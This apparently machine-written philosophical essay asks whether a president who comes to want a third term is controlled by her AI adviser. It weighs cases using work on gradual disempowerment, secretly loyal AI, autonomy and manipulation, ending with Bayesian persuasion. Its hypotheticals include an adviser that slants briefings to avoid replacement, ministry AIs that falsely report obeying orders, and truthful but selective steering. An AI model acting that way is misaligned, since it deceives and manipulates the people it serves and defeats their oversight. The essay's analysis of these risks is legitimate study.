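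Bales's own alternative to force is trade. An AI adviser trying to avoid replacement could offer the president something she already wanted, such as help with her school reform, in exchange for a guarantee that her successor would keep the adviser running. The adviser would not need to change her values, and she would know what she had agreed to.

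## The view that control belongs wholly to neither

In Version B, where the adviser only selected reports the president liked, nobody wanted her to stay in office until she wanted it herself. Perhaps there is no single answer to whether a human or an AI was in control in her case, because several parties can share control and part of it can belong to nobody.

### Sincere help that changes values

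Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that AI systems could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. The systems might give people so much power, so quickly, that people's moral development could not keep up. The president formed her belief in term limits when a president could settle perhaps one big dispute a year. Her adviser might let her settle one a week, and she has never considered how long someone with that much power should hold it. AI systems might also offer options that some part of a person cannot resist, like a more addictive video game. Or they might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, possibly because someone asked for them. If the president asks for the best case against term limits, an honest adviser could write one with a mistake that neither she nor her staff can find.

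Such an adviser means as well as the one in Version A and shows its reasons just as openly, but its reasons are bad.

Dai compared human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs may also mislabel an adversarial example, a picture altered very slightly to fool it. Dai suspected that human values, too, lead to sensible judgments only in a small, hard-to-define region of situations, and to bad judgments in the situations around it. An AI system looking for whatever the president most wants might therefore find something she approves only because her judgment fails there. Her approval would then reflect neither her considered values nor any aim of the system's.

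Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on AI alignment, thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a gut reaction is unreliable. This reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training images. On balance, though, he agreed that some arguments are probably extremely persuasive and wrong. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning do check each other, but both can err in the same direction when a person wants a particular conclusion. For example, a president who enjoys her job will want to conclude that she should stay in it.

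Version B satisfies Paul Christiano's definition of intent alignment. Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what comparing them to flawed classifiers added, and he expected the remedies to be quite different. He also thought that reasoning well about one's values is much harder than manipulating them, though he differed mildly with Dai over how much priority the problem deserved. The dispute was mainly about how far the analogy goes and how urgent the problem is, and no experiment on people's values could settle it at the time.

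Another participant asked how someone's values could misfire if those values are the standard. Dai had no definitive answer, but he pointed out that people already regard some values as less arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and he considered values that come from random extrapolation closer to the second kind.

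### States that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a whole country could reach the president's position without any AI system plotting. In their view, governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

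As companies replace workers with AI systems, a growing share of taxes could come from AI profits, giving the state less reason to represent its citizens. AI could also give the state more influence over culture, making it harder for citizens to organise. Companies that profit from the change could spend some of the money winning over politicians and the public, and then profit more. Anyone who insisted on keeping people in charge would lose ground to competitors who didn't. The economy may grow quickly throughout, so a president who looked only at the usual figures would think she was governing well.

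The state could also stop needing some of the president's own work. AI systems might advise her on which laws to pass, write them and tell her what existing law means, leaving her to sign. In a later online discussion, Jan Kulveit compared this to Britain's tax authority, which is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has little say in either. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company is often closer to its servant.

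He also said that the convincing versions of this story do not require AI that is misaligned in a fairly common sense of the word. In that sense, systems are aligned if they do what their developers want and approve, and are not terrible at resolving conflicts between those wants. They would be misaligned only if "aligned" meant something much more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He thought government AI systems would serve either the state as an institution, with people rubber-stamping the results, or a particular person such as the president. He expected officials and citizens to fight the second arrangement, because it would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. The president's case combines the two, since her adviser obeys her personally and she approves whatever it produces.

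*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. That description fits Version B well but Versions C and D badly, because in each of the latter someone or something was trying to keep the president in office.

### Whether anyone would push back

A critic in the discussion with Kulveit asked why the people in charge would not see the problem coming and change the AI systems' goals. This is a good reply when the harm is something a ruler can see and dislike, such as mass unemployment, but it is weaker when the AI systems have changed what the ruler dislikes, as in the president's case.

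Kulveit doubted that wealth protects people from such influence, since anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence billionaires. The critic answered that powerful people who adopt ideas that are bad for them generally lose power, which limits how far such ideas can spread among the powerful. But the wish to stay in office does not make a president lose power, and politicians who acquire it are, if anything, more likely to be in office later than those who don't.

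Another participant objected to the comparison with kings, who rarely lost their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. The participant conceded that some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded by writers who wanted more power for the people. The court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire's opinions because he was far wittier than the few humorists on its own side. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even a side with 1% of the funding might produce writing about as entertaining as its opponents', and readers could choose the side they preferred. This offers some reassurance that AI systems won't talk humanity into surrendering power, but it is less reassuring for the president. If every opinion is equally well written, she can read only those that flatter her, which is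 roughly how Version B went wrong.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also contain people who organise against changes they dislike, and these people may act before the changes they expect happen. A rumour of failure can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could, in the same way, be enough on its own to cause conflicts that stop or redirect its spread.

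Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect pressure in one part of society to weaken the defences in another. Neither side estimates how likely resistance is to succeed, and Jedlička offers the historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Timing probably matters a lot, because civil servants who oppose a third term can strike while the ministries still need them, but a strike achieves little once AI systems do their jobs.

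### The company behind the ruler

In Version D, the person in control may well be someone at the company that slanted the adviser. Forethought describes a secretly loyal AI system as one that appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought is writing about coups, but slanted briefings could also secretly serve someone else. Wei Dai has argued that AI makes such attacks on people's values easier to carry out than to defend against.

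An executive is the most likely person to create a secret loyalty, but a senior employee, a government official or a foreign power could also do it, and the head of the company might then know no more about it than the president does. Once a company's internal AI systems are secretly loyal, they can pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to build. Forethought expects this to be much easier than creating the first secret loyalty, which other AI systems might detect and oppose. A government that replaced its AI adviser every year with the same company's newest model could therefore keep getting advice with the same slant without knowing it.

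In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to train a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the training took so much technical work. It expected this to become easier as AI systems took over AI research. Outside auditors might also miss the loyalty if they had weaker AI systems than the company or could not see the training data.

Somebody creates a secret loyalty on purpose, whereas the hidden aim in Version C might have arisen by accident in training. Forethought also distinguishes secret loyalties from backdoors, which make a system misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system works for its real master even in situations nobody planned for.

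The slant in Version D might be cruder than a secret loyalty to the company. Suppose the company trains the adviser to favour this president and sells the government a copy that the company can no longer alter. Three years later the company falls out with her, but the briefings still favour her. She stays in office because of the company's earlier preference, even though it now wants her gone. A secretly loyal adviser would have switched to her rival. There is a good case that the company would be ruling through that adviser, but with the cruder one it made a single decision and then lost control of the result.

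### Three questions in place of one

The company's falling-out with the president shows why it helps to divide the question of who rules into three: who could have changed the outcome, whose aims explain it, and who could undo it now.

| Adviser | Who could have changed the outcome? | Whose aims explain it? | Who could undo it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: gives sound evidence | The president, by rejecting the advice | The president's | The president |
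| Version B: selects reports she likes | The president, through her ratings; the developers, through the training | Nobody's | The developers; the president, if someone shows her what her ratings did |
| Version C: has its own aim | The adviser | The adviser's | The president, if she hears from someone who has read the missing reports |
| Version D: has the company's slant | The company | The company's | The president, if she learns of the slant; the company, if it can still retrain the adviser |

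Each answer can also be a matter of degree. In the earlier calculation, the president began by counting an unneeded extra term as −10. Suppose that six years with a fair adviser would have raised this to −6, with everything else unchanged:

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−6) = −0.8

She would still have left. A slanted adviser moves her further, to −2.5, so the total is +2 and she stays. Slightly more than half of the change in her values (4 points out of 7.5) would have happened anyway, but she stays only because of the slant. If fair advice alone had moved her to −4, the total would have been +0.8, and she would have stayed with either adviser. A single percentage for the AI's control would not distinguish its share in changing her mind from its effect on the country.

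A critic might say that this view avoids the question. A general who receives an order from the president can't obey it only to the extent that the wish behind it is her own. The answer is also fairly plain in some of the table's cases. The president rules in Version A, and the adviser determined the outcome in Version C, though the president might still reverse it. Version B is the only case in which nobody's aim explains what happened, so the view that control belongs wholly to neither is most convincing there.

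Defenders of this view can reply that governments can act on each question without agreeing on who rules. They can give the president more power to change the outcome by making sure she hears from people who don't rely on the adviser. Auditors can look for hidden aims by examining the model, its training data and its training code, as Forethought recommends. A government that buys its critical systems from several independent suppliers can undo a mistake more easily, because it can drop one of them. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to estimate degrees of disempowerment, which would be pointless if people could only be in control or out of it.

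The general may not need a theory of control either. If the constitution allows only two terms, he can refuse the president's orders after her second term ends, whichever adviser she had. But she has ordered her adviser to draft legal changes, and if parliament passes them, he loses that reason to refuse. Voters would then have to decide whether to keep her, and would have good reason to ask how she came to change her mind.

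## When a changed preference is still the ruler's own

If voters ask the president why she changed her mind, in all four versions she can sincerely say that she thought about it for years, that nobody forced her and that she is glad to feel as she does. Whether the wish is her own is a question about her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. Philosophers disagree about how to test for autonomy, and their tests give different results for the president.

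### Wanting to have the wish

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test of whether a desire is a person's own in a 1971 essay, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). People have desires about their desires. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and also want to resist the craving. A person has what Frankfurt called a "second-order volition" when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. If the addict takes the drug against his second-order volition, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.

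Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he still takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him and so has made it his own.

The president resembles the willing addict in that she wants to stay and wants that wish to decide what she does. The wish is hers by Frankfurt's test in all four versions, however it arose. But if the adviser in Version C watches for signs that she is wavering and responds with more reports of unrest, her will may not be free either, because she would have acted on the wish to stay in any case. The parallel is imperfect, because the adviser would talk the president out of her objections, whereas the craving would overpower the addict's.

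In a footnote, Frankfurt agrees with Blomberg that two people can each be fully to blame. If someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, that person and the addict would be like two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment, each fully responsible for the light coming on.

Watson objects that Frankfurt's test does not address where second-order attitudes come from. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people to enjoy the lives it has planned for them, and they may well want the desires they have. The president's briefings could similarly have taught her to admire leaders who stay. Watson adds that a desire about a desire is only another desire, with no special authority. He instead distinguishes what a person wants from what she judges to be good. On his theory, she acts unfreely when her own desires keep her from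 what she values most. But he concedes that his theory faces the same objection about origins, since an adviser could change what the president judges to be good.

Sometimes the lower desire may be the more authentic one. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her reluctance may be more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Likewise, if the president in Version C sometimes longs to go home and feels ashamed of it, the adviser may have produced the shame but not the longing.

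Frankfurt explained why a person need not keep questioning her desires at ever higher levels. He thought no further question remains once she identifies with a desire decisively, without reservation or conflict. In Version A, the president has heard good arguments for leaving, so she probably has some reservations about staying. In Version C she has fewer, because the adviser left out the reports that would have raised them. If decisiveness makes a wish her own, then her wish to stay is, oddly, more her own in Version C because the briefings were slanted.

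Gerald Dworkin (1981) adds in *The Concept of Autonomy* that a person must identify with the influences that motivate her, and that the process of identifying must itself meet certain constraints. In a later passage that Colburn quotes, Dworkin explains that these constraints should separate influences that subvert a person's critical faculties, such as hypnotic suggestion, from those that improve them. The evidence in Version A presumably improved the president's judgment, and the hidden selection in Versions C and D subverted it. Version B is harder to classify, and Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of the difference.

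### How the wish developed

Frankfurt's test considers only what the president's desires are like now. It treats whether a desire is her own as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "snapshot property", a feature such as weight or shape that does not depend on how an object came to have it. On historical theories, a desire is her own only if it developed in the right way.

John Christman proposed a historical test in 1991, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception.

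In Version A, the president could see how the adviser was influencing her and did not resist. In Version C, she would almost certainly have resisted if she had seen the adviser choosing reports to avoid being replaced. In Version D, she probably would have resisted too, although a president who already admired the company might not have minded. By the sixth year, she might be grateful to the adviser in Version C or D for what it hid from her. That gratitude would not show that her changed preferences were her own if the briefings had left her unable to examine her motives.

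Slow change makes the test harder to apply. In the earlier calculation, the president's aversion to outstaying her term shrank from −10 to −2.5 over six years:

7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25 points a year

Suppose the president would accept a change of up to 2 points a year, even after learning how the adviser chose the reports, but would have resisted if she had known at the start that the total would be 7.5. The change would pass a review at the end of every year but fail a review of the whole period. Christman's wording refers to the development of the desire, which seems to favour the longer review. But by the time she considers the later years, her preferences have already changed, so she may not object to what she would have resisted in the first year.

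Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition, as written, covers only reflection on how a desire developed. A president might reason well about her briefings in the second year but be unable to reconsider her conclusions in the sixth. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman addresses the separate problem that tests based on self-reflection seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. For example, the president may not know which of some sixty thousand reports changed her mind.

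Sudden changes are easier to judge. In Mele's best-known example, Ann and Beth are philosophers with very different values, until manipulators secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Examining their minds at that point would not distinguish them, yet Ann seems to be living by her own values in a way that Beth is not. Unlike Beth, the president read the reports and drew the conclusions herself, over six years in which she could have stopped at any time.

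In his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues), John Martin Fischer argues that a person is morally responsible for an act if it comes from a process in her mind that responds to reasons and is her own. He allows that a neurosurgeon could implant a new pattern of responding to reasons, which would intuitively be the surgeon's pattern. Nobody implants anything in the president, but suppose that in her first year she would have taken news of a rival's competence as a reason to retire, and in her sixth year she takes it as a threat. She still responds to reasons, but the adviser has changed which facts count as reasons for her. Fischer acknowledges that it will not always be easy to separate problematic manipulation from influences that leave a person responsible.

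### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the options they have. The fox's belief is false, and tasting the grapes would correct it. If he had stopped wanting grapes instead, he would have no false belief to correct.

An adviser could produce such a preference by changing which options the president thinks she has. Suppose it persuades her, rightly or wrongly, that her successor would put her on trial. Retirement now seems out of reach, and within a year she finds the idea dull. She might still feel that way if the threat disappeared.

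Elster's account also casts doubt on her original values. When she took office, the law ruled out a third term, and she was content with two. Perhaps she was content only because she couldn't have a third, as the fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. In that case, an adviser that helped her see how the law could change might have revealed a wish she had suppressed for years. People who say the briefings corrupted her usually treat the values she held on her first day as the authentic ones, but earlier circumstances had shaped those values too.

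Elster approved of some adjustment to circumstances. In what he called character planning, a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wishes to fit them, as when a president takes up gardening because she knows she must retire. Colburn argues that Elster never found a principled way to separate this from adaptive preferences, and offers one based on covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's commitment only while it stays hidden from her. Someone who wants ice cream because a cinema flashed single-frame advertisements during the film can't sincerely give that as her reason. If she learns about the advertisements, she will either find another reason for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox can't sincerely say that he dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them, but the president can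 say that she gardens because she has to retire.

Colburn's test does not require a manipulator, so it is useful for Version B. The president wants to stay because the adviser learned which reports pleased her. If she knew this, she would probably stop treating the reports as a fair picture of the country, so the influence seems covert even though nobody tried to conceal it. But some people know that their newspaper flatters their opinions and still believe it. If the president would do the same, the influence is not covert. Colburn holds that independence requires the absence of covert influence, but he leaves open whether that is enough.

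### Power that the adviser never uses

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy. According to *The two faces of domination in republican political theory*, Pettit holds that one agent dominates another when it can interfere in her choices at will, even if it never does. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

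On this view the president may be unfree even in Version A. She can check the evidence the adviser shows her, but the adviser still chooses which thirty items she sees out of several thousand. If it could start slanting that selection without her noticing, it already dominates her, however fair it has been. She avoids domination only if her checks would catch the slant and she could then stop it.

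Historical theories can give the opposite result. Fischer discusses a voter, Jones, who deliberates in the normal way and votes for the Democrat. A neurosurgeon, Black, has been monitoring his brain and would have forced him to vote that way if he had been about to choose the Republican. Fischer holds Jones responsible because Black played no part in the actual decision. Now suppose the adviser in Version A had been ready to slant its reports if the president leaned towards leaving, but she decided on good evidence to stay, so it never slanted them. On Fischer's theory she is responsible for her decision, as Jones is for his, even though on Pettit's theory the adviser dominated her throughout.

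It is less clear that an AI system can dominate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that republicans of this school tend to think only agents can dominate, and that an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. If the adviser in Version B has no beliefs or desires, it can't dominate the president. Its developers still can if they are able to retrain it without her consent, even though they never wanted to influence her.

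*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) separates "horizontal" domination, in which citizens dominate one another, from the "vertical" question of how the state treats them. Version D combines the two. The company is a private body with power over one person, but she commands the army and the tax office, so the company's power extends to everyone she governs.

Protecting the president might also create new sources of domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, and that this power would also let them dominate any individual. Similarly, auditors with the authority to change what the adviser shows the president could protect her from the adviser, but unless someone checks them, they could also interfere with her choices. A supporter of Pettit's view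 can reply that a properly controlled power is not a power to interfere at will. The president would then need an arrangement in which no single party, including the auditors, could alter her briefings unnoticed.

### Whether it matters who does the influencing

Derk Pereboom has an argument that challenges the distinction between manipulation and ordinary influence. IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, published an abridged version of the argument's first case, in which neuroscientists can alter the brain of a man called Plum with a radio-like device. Just before Plum reasons about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, which guarantees that he will decide to kill White. He would not have done so without the intervention.

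In Pereboom's second case, the scientists program Plum at the beginning of his life. In the third, his family and community train him to reason egoistically. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, where earlier events make every later one inevitable. As Demetriou notes in *The Soft-line Solution*, Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the usual conditions for responsibility in all four cases. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no case differs in a relevant way from the next, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth either.

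A parallel argument about the president could begin with Version C, where her adviser seems to have manipulated her by design. It could then move to Version B, where the same thirty reports reach her every morning and cause the same changes in her mind, but nobody intends those changes. The last case would be a president who grew up in a family that admired strong leaders. If the president does not own her wish in Version C, it is hard to say why she owns it in Version B, or why the president in the last case owns hers. Garnett (2015) puts the general challenge to people who think freedom is compatible with determinism, asking why it should matter whether another person controls our choices if natural forces can do so without making us unfree.

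Some critics reply that Plum could be responsible even in the first case. Others look for a difference between the cases. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation changes the causal process so much that Plum is no longer exercising intentional agency. This reply would not excuse the president in Version C, because the adviser never touched her brain. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, writes that Pereboom significantly weakened his argument after Demetriou's criticism but did not need to.

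Whether or not determinism is true, Version A differs from the others in what the president's wish to stay depended on. In Version A, it depended on the state of the country. If the provinces had been calm, the adviser would have reported it, and the president might have left. In the other versions, her wish depended largely on the selection of reports, so she could have received alarming ones even if the provinces had been calm. By this standard, it matters little whether anyone intended the slant, and Version B belongs with C and D.

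The adviser's intention does affect what happens next. Suppose a friend tells the president about a peaceful province and she becomes curious. In Version B, she starts to approve of reports on peaceful provinces, and the adviser selects more of them. In Version C, the adviser notices her curiosity and works against it. She is therefore more likely to recover on her own in Version B, even if her wish to stay is no more authentic there than in Version C.

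Pereboom's conclusion also leaves voters free to question her. He denies the kind of responsibility that would make a person deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. He accepts another kind, in which it can be reasonable to ask someone why she made a decision and whether she thinks it was right, and to judge her character by her answers.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
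|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she wants this wish to move her | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Dworkin: she identifies with it, and nothing subverted her judgment | Hers | Unclear | Not hers | Not hers |
| Christman: she would not have resisted its development | Hers | Hers only if she would not have minded agreeable reports | Not hers | Probably not hers |
| Colburn: its explanation does not have to stay hidden from her | Hers | Probably not hers | Not hers | Not hers |
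| Pettit: nobody could interfere in her choices at pleasure | Free only if she could catch and stop a slant | Unfree if the developers can retrain the adviser unchecked | Unfree | Unfree |

Elster's account gives no fixed result for any version, because even sound evidence could lead the president to adapt her wishes to her options. The strongest objection to Frankfurt's test is its result for Version C, where a sufficiently thorough adviser could produce both the president's wish and her approval of it. Pettit's test, by contrast, is too strict. Even a king with one trusted secretary would count as unfree, so the test is less useful for choosing between an honest adviser and a dishonest one. Christman's and Colburn's tests come closest to what most people would probably conclude about Versions A and C, but applying either to Version B requires guessing how the president would react to learning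 the truth.

### Autonomy and the power to govern

Knowing whether the president is autonomous is not enough to establish whether she governs, because a ruler can have either autonomy or freedom without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some conceptions, the power to put one's desires into effect.

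Suppose Christman is right and the president's wish to stay is not her own in Version C. Ministers still carry out her orders, courts still apply the laws she signs, and she can still send troops to the border. She governs the country, though her decisions about her own tenure follow the wish the adviser implanted. Some philosophers also treat autonomy as a feature of a person's whole life. On that view, she could still be autonomous despite this one wish.

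A president could keep her original values, and still intend to leave after two terms, while the AI systems running her ministries ignore her orders and send her convincing reports that they have carried them out. Frankfurt argued that someone who has unknowingly lost the power to act may have a will as free as before. This president can still form her wishes as freely as she did on her first day, even though she no longer has any control over her government.

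The president in Version C could do more harm, because people obey her. A court reviewing her decree to stay could establish whether she signed it and whether the law allowed it. The judges, some of whom she appointed, would have to choose one of these tests before they could decide whether the wish behind the decree was hers.

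## Telling honest advice from manipulation

The judges could ask how the adviser treated the president instead of whether her wish is her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so proof that the adviser manipulated her would not prove that her wish was someone else's. It would still show that the adviser had treated her badly, which would give the government a reason to replace the adviser.

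In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Good advice can do that too. In Version A, sound evidence led the president to want a third term she had not wanted before. A definition of manipulation therefore has to include what a manipulator does differently from an honest adviser.

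### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that manipulation differs from honest persuasion because it is hidden. They define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides, in a way she is not aware of and could not easily discover. Persuasion offers her reasons she can assess, and coercion leaves her only one reasonable option, but both are usually done openly. People who discover that they were manipulated feel played because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time.

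This fits Versions C and D. The president knew that the adviser chose thirty reports a day, but not what it chose them for. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses Radim Belohrad's proposal, which may fit even better because it requires only that the manipulator's intention be hidden. Version B falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition because nobody intended to influence her, although she was just as unaware of how her ratings affected the briefings.

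Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows one from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though his tactic is obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed, so strictly speaking he only attempted manipulation.

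That reply doesn't work for another of Klenk's examples, which comes from Gorin. An employee wants a promotion that might go to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. She relapses, and he gets the job. He makes no secret of his motive, but most people would still call what he did manipulation.

Klenk also explains why the hidden-influence view is attractive. If a person knows about an influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept roughly this division in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They count an influence that someone knows about as persuasion if she assents to it and as coercion if she does not, so they think manipulation probably has to be covert. But the recovering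 alcoholic did not welcome her colleague's influence, and he never took away her option of refusing a drink.

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. The incentive alone doesn't establish whether the system manipulates people, because a system might never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

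### What the adviser was trying to do

Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to give someone a faulty mental state, such as an unjustified belief, desire or emotion, whether or not the attempt is hidden. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago manipulates Othello by stoking a jealousy that Iago knows is baseless. A guilt trip also counts if it aims to make someone feel more guilt than the situation warrants.

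*Interpersonal Manipulation* considers this kind of account the most influential but rejects it. As the paper describes the account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator himself thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. By that standard, Janice's father in Barnhill's story isn't manipulating her, because he thinks it is appropriate for her to feel extremely guilty. Judging him by the correct norms instead of his own would solve this problem, but then any honest adviser who exaggerated a danger by mistake would also count as a manipulator.

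The account is even harder to apply to values, because people disagree about which values are faulty. A court could more easily show that the president overestimated the unrest in the provinces than that she ought to believe in term limits. The adviser in Version C may have no opinion about term limits. Its goal was to avoid replacement, and it would have used a sound argument for staying as readily as a bad one.

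Klenk's account covers this case. He originally called manipulation "careless" influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, though many are clever schemers, so he now calls his account the indifference view. On this view, a manipulator is indifferent to whether his target sees the reasons that bear on her decision. He chooses a method because it works, and it is only a coincidence if the method also shows her good reasons.

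Klenk's definition covers Version B more easily than the others do. The adviser selected reports because the president liked them, and it would have selected a misleading report as readily as an informative one. The definition doesn't require proof that the adviser wanted her to stay.

But the indifference view seems too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A pianist who plays something cheerful at dinner because it always lifts the president's mood is not trying to show her any reasons, yet few people would accuse him of manipulating her. Now suppose an AI adviser sincerely believes that she should stay and wants her to understand why, but leaves out the reports on the other side because it thinks they would only confuse her. The indifference view would not count this as manipulation, because the adviser is trying to show her reasons, even though it has also settled the question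 for her.

Carroll and colleagues define intent for AI systems without assuming that the systems have humanlike minds. A system intends to influence someone if an observer can make sense of its behaviour as planning how the influence will serve some objective. One possible test they suggest is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. By this test, the adviser in Version C intends to keep the president in office, since it would work against any new curiosity about peaceful provinces. The adviser in Version B would go along with her curiosity, so at most it intends to please her. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and people might not recognise an AI system's planning as planning to influence anyone.

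### Harm compared with what

Manipulation can have good results. Carroll and colleagues discuss organ donation forms. Making donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort, and some people consider this a beneficial manipulation. A definition that required all four elements, including harm, would exclude it, unless overriding someone's judgment counts as a harm in itself.

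Leaving harm out causes the opposite problem. An AI tutor that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what its pupils believe. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation, which would make both the tutor and the adviser in Version C manipulative.

Judging harm also requires a comparison, because a large change in a person isn't necessarily harmful. A news service, for example, can change its readers a lot by informing them. Researchers have tried to estimate how a person would have changed without the system, which is the no-AI baseline. For the president, the baseline could be briefings from civil servants, briefings from another company's AI system or no briefings. She might have come to want a third term even if civil servants had briefed her, and people who disagree about term limits will probably disagree about which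 comparison is fair.

### Steering with true statements

An adviser can steer someone without lying. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, telling a person about real, recent plane crashes is enough to stop her boarding a plane. Framing can have a similar effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate.

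The president's adviser might reply that it has to choose thirty reports out of several thousand, so some slant is unavoidable. The encyclopedia answers this kind of defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, any selection the adviser makes will influence the president, but it doesn't have to choose reports in order to keep her in office.

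The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) how much an adviser can achieve while reporting truthfully. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but it also works as a briefing. A threat to the country is real with a probability of 30%. The president will send troops only if she thinks the probability is at least 50%, so without further information she never sends them. The adviser wants her to send them whether or not the threat is real. It can choose which intelligence test to run, but it must report the result truthfully. It chooses a test that always gives a warning when the threat is real and also gives one in 3 of 7 cases when it is not. The chance of a warning is

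0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the chance that the threat is real after a warning is

0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

A warning is therefore just enough to make her act, and she sends troops 60% of the time instead of never. With a test that made no mistakes, she would send them 30% of the time. The adviser can't raise the figure above 60%. The ruler's estimates must average 30%, and she acts only when her estimate is at least 50%, so she can act at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the time.

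This calculation assumes that the president knows the 30% figure and the test's rate of false alarms, and that she revises her estimate correctly. It also assumes that she has no other source of information, that she acts when the probability is exactly 50%, and that the adviser can't change the test or hide the result afterwards. If she wrongly believed that the test never gave false alarms, the adviser could choose a test that always gave a warning, and she would send troops every time.

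She knows how the test works, so nothing about it is hidden in the way that Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. Her estimate of 50% is also correct, so she has no faulty belief. Klenk's account applies, however, because the adviser chose the test for its effect on her. Her threshold of 50% implies that an unnecessary deployment does as much harm as a necessary one does good. In 100 such cases she would make 30 necessary deployments and 30 unnecessary ones, and their effects would cancel out. She is therefore no worse off than she would be without an adviser, but much worse off than she would be with an accurate test.

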